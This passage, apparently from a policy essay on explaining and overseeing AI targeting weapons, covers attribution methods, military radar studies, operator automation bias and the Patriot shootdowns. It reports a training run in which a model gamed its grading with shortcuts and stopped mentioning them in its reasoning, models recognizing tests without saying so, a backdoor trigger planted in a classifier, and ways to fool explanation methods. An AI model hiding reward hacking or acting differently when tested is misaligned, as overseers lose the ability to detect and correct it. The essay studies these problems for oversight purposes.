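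The Swedish drone that bombed its own target relied, according to Amir, on a map that a person had drawn, so the demonstration also tested that map. A different mapmaker, or one working at night under fire, might have produced a different result. An army that wants to know how reliable such a weapon is should include map preparation in its trials and use ordinary crews rather than the company's engineers.

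Results from real operations would be the best evidence about people and software together, but they are hard to interpret. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence that Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI in targeting, reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, contrary to its advocates' claims. The report does not by itself show that the software caused the additional deaths, because more strikes, denser cities or looser rules of engagement could also increase them. To separate these causes, the armed forces would have to compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without the software.

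## Producing explanations of a targeting model and checking that they are true

Trials can show how often a weapon picks the wrong target, but they often don't show why, so engineers use explanation methods to look for the cause. These explanations also come from software and can be wrong, so someone has to check them before a reviewer relies on them.

### A confidence score is not an explanation

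Policy papers often treat confidence scores and explanations as the same thing, as the Hague study did with its face-recognition example. An operator can see from a figure such as 99.9% how highly the software scores a label, but not why.

Suppose two classifiers both give a truck a score of 0.97 for being a rocket launcher. One responds to the rack of tubes, and the other to tyre tracks in mud, because most launchers in its training pictures had just crossed a field. Both could be well calibrated on the army's test range, but they would behave very differently on a paved road. If a supplier's "explainable" product displays only percentages, the reviewer can check its calibration but still doesn't know what the classifier responds to.

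An explanation has to connect the model's output to something in the image or the model. *Explainability and Robustness of AI with an outlook on military applications* (Wimmer, Soria et al., 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single output, from global ones, which cover a model's behaviour in general. Much of the research has gone into local explanations. One convincing local explanation is of limited use to a legal reviewer, who approves a weapon for use on thousands of images that have not been taken yet.

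### What the main methods would show about a launcher classifier

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of a picture that influenced the model's output. The simplest kind gives each pixel xᵢ the brightness |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where f(x) is the launcher score for a picture x. This brightness measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does a similar calculation on one of the network's later layers and produces a coarser map. Wimmer and colleagues note that Grad-CAM is fast and locates objects well.

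For the launcher drone, a bright patch over the mud would be a warning. A bright patch over the tubes is harder to interpret, because the network could be recognizing launch tubes or any bundle of long cylinders. A truck carrying drainpipes might produce much the same map. The map shows which pixels were influential, but the engineer has to guess what features the network detected in them.

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single picture. The best-known method, LIME, might divide the launcher picture into 50 patches, hide a random selection of them in each of 1,000 copies, and record the classifier's score for every copy. It then fits a formula to the results:

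score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₅₀z₅₀

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and copies that resemble the original get more weight. A large b for the patches over the tubes means that hiding them lowers the score. The formula applies only to close variants of that picture, and it may approximate the model poorly even for those.

Wimmer and colleagues also warn that people can deceive such methods. A classifier can learn to recognize the patchy copies as artificial and respond to them harmlessly, while still relying on a bad cue in real pictures. A supplier with a contract at stake has a reason to do this, so the reviewer should have someone other than the supplier run the method.

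Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's output. If shortening the tubes on a vehicle by a metre changes the label from "launcher" to "truck", engineers learn roughly where the boundary between the two lies and can build test loads on either side of it. But the smallest change may be faint noise that could never appear on a real vehicle, so engineers have to restrict the search to changes that could happen, such as a different load, colour or background.

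Concept-based methods explain a model using concepts that people already have. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that do not. They find the direction inside the network that separates the two sets, then measure how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class, such as zebra. An engineer could test a targeting model for tubes, mud and green paint in the same way. The method can only test concepts that somebody thinks of, so it will not reveal the effect of drainpipes unless the engineer thinks to test for them. The explanations may also be wrong, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) measures how far they depart from the model.

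### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For a classifier, the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Suppose a launcher classifier uses a vehicle's shape and its heat, and engineers measure the score with each combination:

| Features available | Launcher score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
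| Shape only | 0.5 |
| Heat only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The amount a feature adds to the score depends on the order in which the features are added. If shape comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If it comes after heat, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. The Shapley value of shape is the average of these gains, 0.5. Heat adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

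A Shapley value is easy to misread as the amount the score would fall without that feature. Heat has a value of 0.3 in this example, but the score would fall by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5, if the engine were cold. The difference arises because shape and heat together add 0.2 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley calculation splits that extra 0.2 equally between them.

For any number of features n, the value of feature i is

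φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v is the score when only those features are available. The number of measurements grows from four for two features to about a million for 20. The full calculation is impossible for a picture with 10,000 pixels, so programs either sample the combinations or group the pixels into a few regions.

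Engineers also have to decide what to put in place of a feature they remove. Black usually means cold in a thermal image, so painting the engine black to "remove" its heat shows the classifier a cold truck rather than a truck of unknown temperature. Different replacements can give different Shapley values for the same classifier, so a reviewer should ask which one the supplier used.

### The ground beneath the tanks

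*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) applies these methods to military targets more thoroughly than most published studies. Li, Yang and colleagues used MSTAR, an old benchmark of radar images of military vehicles, and divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. Three regions give only eight combinations, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. To remove a region, they replaced it with faint random noise, which differs from the vehicle, the ground and the dark shadow.

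They tested eight networks, four of which appear here:

| Network | Credit to the ground | Credit to the vehicle | Credit to the shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

The ground received between 27% and 50% of the credit across the eight networks, and the most accurate network relied on it most. The ground does not show what makes a vehicle a tank, but the vehicles stood on grassland that varied in height, density and moisture, all of which affect how it reflects radar. Each type of vehicle therefore tended to appear with its own kind of ground. The test images came from similar scenes, so relying on the ground barely reduced the networks' accuracy in the test.

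In A-ConvNet, the vehicle itself made a negative contribution for four of the ten vehicle types, so covering it with noise would have helped the network classify it correctly.

Li and colleagues then varied the brightness of the ground at random, so that it no longer correlated with vehicle type. The ground's share of the credit fell, although the larger networks kept using its texture. This is stronger evidence than the Shapley values alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change. The result also fits Shaya's later finding that a network can identify most of the vehicles from the ground alone. The Shapley values indicate that networks trained on whole images use the ground too.

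*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that accuracy falls steadily as the background gets stronger, and proposes a change to training that should reduce the background's influence. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey of about 260 research contributions, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) call for larger datasets and fairer benchmarks. Reviewers should read the titles of new radar benchmarks carefully. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for "SAR image interpretation", which here means the interpretation of radar images by models rather than the interpretation of the models themselves.

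### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA began its explainable AI programme in May 2017, and much of the field's later work builds on it. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes the goal as AI systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails and why it did not do something else. The research teams developed models that people can read directly, deep networks that learn more explainable features, and methods that fit a simple model to a black box's inputs and outputs.

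Salmanowitz hoped in 2018 that work on explainable AI would let testers see, in simulation, which cues a weapon prioritized and how it handled unfamiliar ones. Debate about distinction could then focus on whether the weapon's decisions were accurate enough, rather than on whether anyone could predict them.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's summary of the results for DARPA, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, though researchers supervised only 1,900 of them. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to estimate from them how much an explanation would help a particular crew.

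In one study, software checked medical images for collapsed lungs and explained each answer with examples of what it had learned. Radiologists could predict the software's answer better than the patient's condition. They had learned how the software behaves, including where it goes wrong. A weapons reviewer needs roughly the same knowledge of a targeting model.

Another technique, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network used in training, and corrects the classification if the two do not match. It raised accuracy on a set of similar aircraft types from 87.5% to 88.9%. The gain is small, but it shows that explanations can help improve a classifier as well as describe it.

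The programme's work on poisoned classifiers is the most relevant to weapons. An attacker who can tamper with training data can plant a backdoor, for example by teaching the network that any vehicle with a yellow square on its roof is harmless. Ordinary tests will not find the backdoor, because their pictures contain no yellow squares. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that generates altered pictures. A person can use these to guess the trigger and then test the guess. Turek reports that in September 2020 a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. The researchers also found that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so a third party could exploit a backdoor somebody else planted.

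Testing explanations on thousands of people was unusual. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, from a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reviewed more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI to find how many support their claims about human understanding with evidence from people.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody can tell just by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to what caused the output. An engineer who expects the network to use the tubes will be pleased by a heat map that highlights them, whether or not the network used them.

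*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, showed that a saliency map can look convincing even when it depends little on what the model learned. The researchers took a trained image classifier and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognize anything, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed completely. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the higher layers were scrambled, and still neatly outlined the object in the picture. These methods behaved much like an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

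In a second check, the researchers trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Both checks take little effort, and a supplier who offers heat maps should be able to show the results. Passing them shows only that the map depends on the model, and the map may still highlight the wrong things.

In a deletion test, testers remove the patches that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the score drops, then do the same with randomly chosen patches. If removing the highest-ranked patches lowers the score no more than removing random ones, the explanation is useless. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports an evaluation with the same purpose on ten image datasets. The explanations from its self-explaining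 networks beat random ones in all 40 comparisons and matched or beat a reference method in 36.

However, the evaluation used only pictures that the network had classified correctly, between 338 and 492 per collection. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a weapons reviewer most needs explanations of mistakes, and a method that is faithful on easy pictures could be unreliable on confusing ones. The reviewer should ask for a separate result on misclassified civilian vehicles.

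Any deletion test can also mislead, since the score may fall simply because a truck with grey squares over it looks unlike anything in the training pictures. Engineers can retrain the network on pictures with missing patches, as Shaya did, but then they are testing a different network from the one in the weapon.

Synthetic pictures avoid some of this trouble because their designers know the right answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) proposes this approach. For the launcher drone, a designer could generate trucks that are identical except for the tubes and train a classifier on them. Since only the tubes differ, an explanation that highlights the wheels must be wrong. Such a test is better for rejecting explanation methods than for approving them, because a method that succeeds on clean synthetic trucks may still fail on muddy ones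 half hidden by smoke.

A faithful explanation can also reveal a fault in the model. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) separates four criteria and describes how an explanation can do well on some and badly on others. For example, an explanation is aligned if it directly underlies the prediction, and meaningful if it detects relevant signals. If a classifier relies on mud to identify launchers, an explanation that highlights the mud is aligned but not meaningful. The explanation correctly shows the fault, and the army should reject the classifier. A supplier who tunes the explanations until they look sensible would hide the fault.

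### What feature attributions cannot tell anyone

One mathematical limit is that a feature's Shapley value may not show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower a model's score. Suppose two classifiers both give a truck a launcher score of 0.1 if it carries no tubes and 0.9 if it carries tubes four metres long. If only tube length varies, its Shapley value is 0.8 for both classifiers. But when the tubes are five metres long, the first classifier's score rises to 0.95 and the second's falls to 0.2. A reviewer therefore cannot use the Shapley value to determine whether longer tubes make an attack more likely.

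Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is widespread. Their results cover attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the values add up to the difference between the score and a baseline, and linear, meaning that the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients, which are commonly used to make heat maps. For reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score.

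The radar study is still useful. Li and colleagues asked how much the ground contributes compared with noise, which Shapley values are designed to measure, and they confirmed the result by changing the ground. The theorem does rule out the common shortcut of using a feature's Shapley value to infer what would happen if the feature changed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. An engineer could generate pictures of tubes from one to eight metres long and plot the model's score for each. The reviewer could then read the answer from the plot, at least for pictures like those, and anyone could check it.

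### Reasons written in words

Software that plans attacks may include a language model, which can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences before answering. A commander can read this reasoning more easily than a heat map. But the text is another output of the model, and training can change the text without changing the behaviour it describes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good grade without properly doing the task, and a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the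 solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If shortcuts increased in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the text would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

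An army could make the same mistake if it trained a planning model and penalized every plan whose reasoning mentioned civilians near the target. The model might learn to choose safer targets, or to leave the civilians out of its reasoning. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and a reviewer should ask whether a supplier follows the same rule.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

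Researchers have tried to translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns the numbers inside the original model into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The reconstruction will fail if the description doesn't carry information about the numbers.

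During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for any weapon that contains a language model, because a system that recognizes a test may behave differently in use. The researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods. This was necessary because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could in principle carry the right information in misleading words.

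Lindsey considers such tools promising enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier. If these laboratories cannot yet fully explain their own models, a weapons supplier who claims to fully explain a large model should expect to be questioned closely. The translation method would not work on a drone's image classifier, because a classifier cannot write and so a copy of it could not act as a translator.

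### Should the army use a readable model instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it misleads people in the other 10%, and they cannot tell when. She also shows that, for the same picture of a dog, the heat map for "husky" can look almost the same as the one for "flute".

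*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) measures this kind of error on lending data. It treats each explanation as a rule, uses the rule to predict decisions, and checks how often the rule predicts approval when the model does not approve. For LIME, this false positive rate was about 20% on one dataset, 16% on another and 3% on a third. For explanations taken directly from a readable set of rules, it was zero on all three.

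Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones on data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions. Some targeting problems involve data of this kind. The Phalanx, for example, works from speed and course, and an engineer can read its criteria. The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Turek includes a well-known DARPA chart in which performance falls as explainability rises, but the chart is labelled "notional", so it illustrates an assumption and does not report measurements.

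A camera, however, supplies pixels, and the system must identify tubes and wheels in them before a readable rule can be applied. For pictures, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Such a network could justify a label by showing that this rack of tubes resembles that one, but the comparison depends on a neural network that people can't read. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) found that the similarity the network computes can differ from the similarity people see. Slight noise or image compression that people hardly notice could change which parts the network rated as similar.

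Radar researchers have run into the same difficulty. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for giving the network interpretable inputs while leaving its internal features opaque, and proposes a recognizer whose reasoning people can follow. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* takes a related approach, using networks that build each prediction directly from its explanation. The explanation is then guaranteed to underlie the prediction, but the paper acknowledges that it may not capture a meaningful signal. A readable model trained on MSTAR could still rely on the grass around the target, though its engineers would have a better chance of noticing.

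Wood raises a different objection, which applies to explanations of every kind. Soldiers have long worked with animals in combat even though they could not explain the animals' choices, because training taught them when the animals were reliable. He thinks people can work with an opaque machine in the same way if they can predict its behaviour. This argument is persuasive when the machine operates in familiar conditions and a handler can intervene, but less so for a drone without a radio link over an unfamiliar town, where experience with the drone may not apply and nobody can call it back.

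Readable models also make it easier for an enemy to learn how to deceive the weapon. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* examines how an attacker could use explanations to train a copy of a model. It proposes giving accurate explanations that reveal as little of the whole model as possible. An armed force could similarly show an inspector the full model and show everyone else less of it.

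Rudin's argument is strongest for the final decision and weakest for perception, so a sensible design would separate the two. Separate networks could detect tubes, a firing mount and a military chassis, and a short, readable rule could require all three before the software labels anything a launcher. Testers could measure each detector's error rate, and a reviewer could read the rule and notice if it omitted the firing mount. The software would then mistake a truck full of drainpipes for a launcher only if all three detectors were wrong. The army should accept a single opaque network only if the supplier shows that it makes substantially fewer dangerous mistakes in realistic trials.

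### Finding faults before deployment

Explanations are most useful when engineers treat them as suggestions for tests. If a heat map highlights the tubes, engineers could photograph trucks carrying drainpipes, scaffolding and timber, and count how often the classifier labels them as launchers. If the rate is too high, they can add such trucks to the training pictures, retrain the network and repeat the count with loads that were not in the training pictures.

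The best results described above also came about this way. The radar researchers suspected that the ground was affecting the model's output, so they changed it and observed the effect. The Carnegie Mellon tool let people guess a backdoor's trigger and then test it. An unfaithful explanation at this stage may waste an afternoon of the engineers' time, but people could die if an operator relied on one during an attack.

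Salmanowitz suggested a bolder use, in which a weapon attacks only if its own explanation meets set criteria. A governor could block any attack unless the vehicle received at least 60% of the credit for its label. With three regions, this takes only eight runs of the classifier, which a small computer might manage in flight. The rule would stop some attacks caused by the classifier relying on the ground, but not one caused by its relying on the drainpipes, because they are on the vehicle. The governor would also need software to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. Li and colleagues had ready-made outlines based on computer models of the ten MSTAR vehicles, but an army would not have these for every vehicle in a foreign town.

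Finding a fault in a targeting model through its explanations is much stronger evidence than finding none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that an AI system has harmful aims, but says that "failure to do so tells us little". If the explanations point to mud, and a test on dry ground confirms it, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse approval. If they point to the tubes in every picture, the drone may still attack a builder's truck carrying drainpipes, so the reviewer needs the drainpipe trials before approving its use near a town.

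## Using explanations and governor warnings during an operation

An engineer can spend an afternoon checking one explanation against test pictures, but people have much less time during an operation. A commander may have an hour to decide whether to launch, and an operator watching the drone's video may have seconds. Once the radio link fails, nobody can read anything the drone produces. For the launcher drone, the useful information differs at each stage.

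| Stage | What people can still do | Information that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Choose the area, time and target type, or cancel the mission | Where the drone's recognition fails; which constraints are active; the age of the maps and lists |
| In flight, with a link | Cancel an attack or challenge a refusal | One fact about the target that the operator can check; the reason for a refusal; what the next command will do |
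| In flight, without a link | Nothing | None for people; the governor needs limits it can apply alone |

How much the operator can do in flight depends on the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, describe a scale that runs from a person selecting every target to a person having no role after activation. In between, a person may have to approve each attack or only be able to cancel it. Much of the evidence below comes from systems that give advice or ask for approval. That evidence applies to an autonomous weapon as long as someone supervises the weapon and can intervene.

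### What the commander needs before launch

If engineers have found that the drone mistakes drainpipes for launch tubes, the finding can protect people only once the commander knows about it. A sentence such as "in tests, this drone labelled 30 of 100 trucks carrying long pipes as launchers" would convey this better than a heat map. The commander could then ask whether there are building sites in the search area.

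ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US military certify such systems before awarding a contract, partly to establish where each can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

The commander also needs to know which of the governor's constraints are active and how old the data behind them are. Staff at headquarters could test the governor on a simulation of the planned route, using the latest map. If it blocks attacks near a clinic that closed last year, they can correct the list of protected sites before the operation, when no one is under pressure.

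### How much an operator can read

Suppose the drone recognizes a truck from one kilometre away, flies towards it at 50 metres per second and needs 80 metres to turn away. The operator has (1,000 − 80) / 50, or about 18 seconds, to cancel the attack. If the video and the command together take a second to travel, about 17 seconds are left. A 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds to read at four words per second, which leaves about two seconds to look at the truck. If smoke cuts the recognition range to 300 metres, the operator has about 3.4 seconds after the same delay, and reading just 13 words would leave no time to look at the truck.

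Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive enough understandable information about the machine's processing, and an explanation of why it is about to act. That is realistic for a strike planned over hours. During a weapon's final approach, an operator has time for little more than a short label such as "tubes, no firing mount detected", and the label helps only if people make better decisions with it.

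### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system. Participants judged whether beer and Amazon reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

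Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The group's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

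Experiments in which the AI gave explanations tended to show larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not establish cause, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. An army that has already decided to show operators the software's label also needs to know whether the label works better with an explanation than without one, which a comparison with people working alone does not show.

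Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, made that comparison in a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory. They asked 320 people to make 20 decisions each, predicting whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

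The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. The type of explanation accounted for about 1% of the variation, which is well within chance. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so a calm, factual tone does not prevent misplaced trust. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and raised reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off.

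The participants were members of the public doing civilian tasks, and a small improvement in accuracy could have escaped a study of this size. For a weapon, though, accuracy can hide the more important change. Suppose a drone proposes 100 attacks, 90 on launchers and 10 on civilian trucks:

| | Approved attacks on launchers | Approved attacks on civilian trucks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
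| Label only | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 79 |
| Label and explanation | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 85 |

In this invented case, the explanation raises the operator's accuracy from 79% to 85% but also doubles the number of attacks on civilians. Trials of explanation displays should therefore report how often operators approve wrong targets separately from how often they approve right ones.

Explanations can persuade an operator that a label is correct because they usually contain only reasons for it. An operator who sees a box around the "launch tubes" has a reason to see launch tubes. If the tubes are actually drainpipes, the explanation can mislead the operator even if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately shows what the system relied on.

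*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive. In the second task, the explanations contained hardly any useful information that people lacked. By the same reasoning, a box around plainly visible tubes adds nothing to the video, but a note that the vehicle's engine is cold might help if it comes from an infrared sensor whose readings the operator cannot see.

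### Automation bias in a military task

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was correct was random.

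People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people easier to influence than either a weaker or a stronger one. But changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures don't measure how often the advice led people into error.

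Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Because the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, the risk when it was wrong was roughly twice as high, at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public according to the researchers' statistical model.

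This is encouraging for armies that train people well, but it does not show that training was the reason. The cadets took part three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were already better at the task, although the model adjusts for practice scores. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A drone operator may see the word "launcher" on the screen before forming an opinion about the truck, which leaves more room for bias.

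Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the published count of 516 trials.

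Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the experimenters described its source as extensively tested, even though that source was right no more often than the untested one. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it would be one only if the description were true. An army should therefore be careful with phrases like "extensively tested" in a briefing, and give the false-alarm rate for the place where the drone will fly.

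### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles and shoots them down. In one mode an operator has to authorize each engagement, and in another the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Programmers had written broad criteria to cover such missiles worldwide, and a descending aircraft could meet those criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio signal from the ground, had a fault that the aircrew did not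 know about. The Patriot crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide and, according to FlightGlobal, was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognizing false alarms. Had the crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

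An explanation of the label might have made things worse. A faithful explanation could have been that the object was descending like a missile and had not answered the identification signal. Both statements were true and supported firing. The crew needed evidence against firing, such as that friendly aircraft were using that route to land.

Hawley (2017) recounts the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered units to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18. An explanation of the track would not have corrected the officer's mistake about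 the controls, but a display warning that the command would fire a missile might have.

Operator carelessness doesn't fully explain either case. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* points out that Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator nevertheless confirmed a wrong identification by hand. An organization can build automation bias into its rules, which a better screen will do little to remove.

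The Navy left more of the work to people in its similar AEGIS system, but that did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

SpaceNews reports that a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, doubts that a larger role is enough, because people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within a minute. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he writes that such errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. His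 account favours deciding as much as possible in advance.

### Designs that reduce misplaced trust

One useful change is to let people judge before they see the software's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments gives more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice. For the launcher drone, an operator could look at the unlabelled video and press "launcher", "other" or "unsure". The attack would go ahead only if the operator and the software both chose "launcher". This takes no reading time, but it requires enough operators and a video clear enough to judge.

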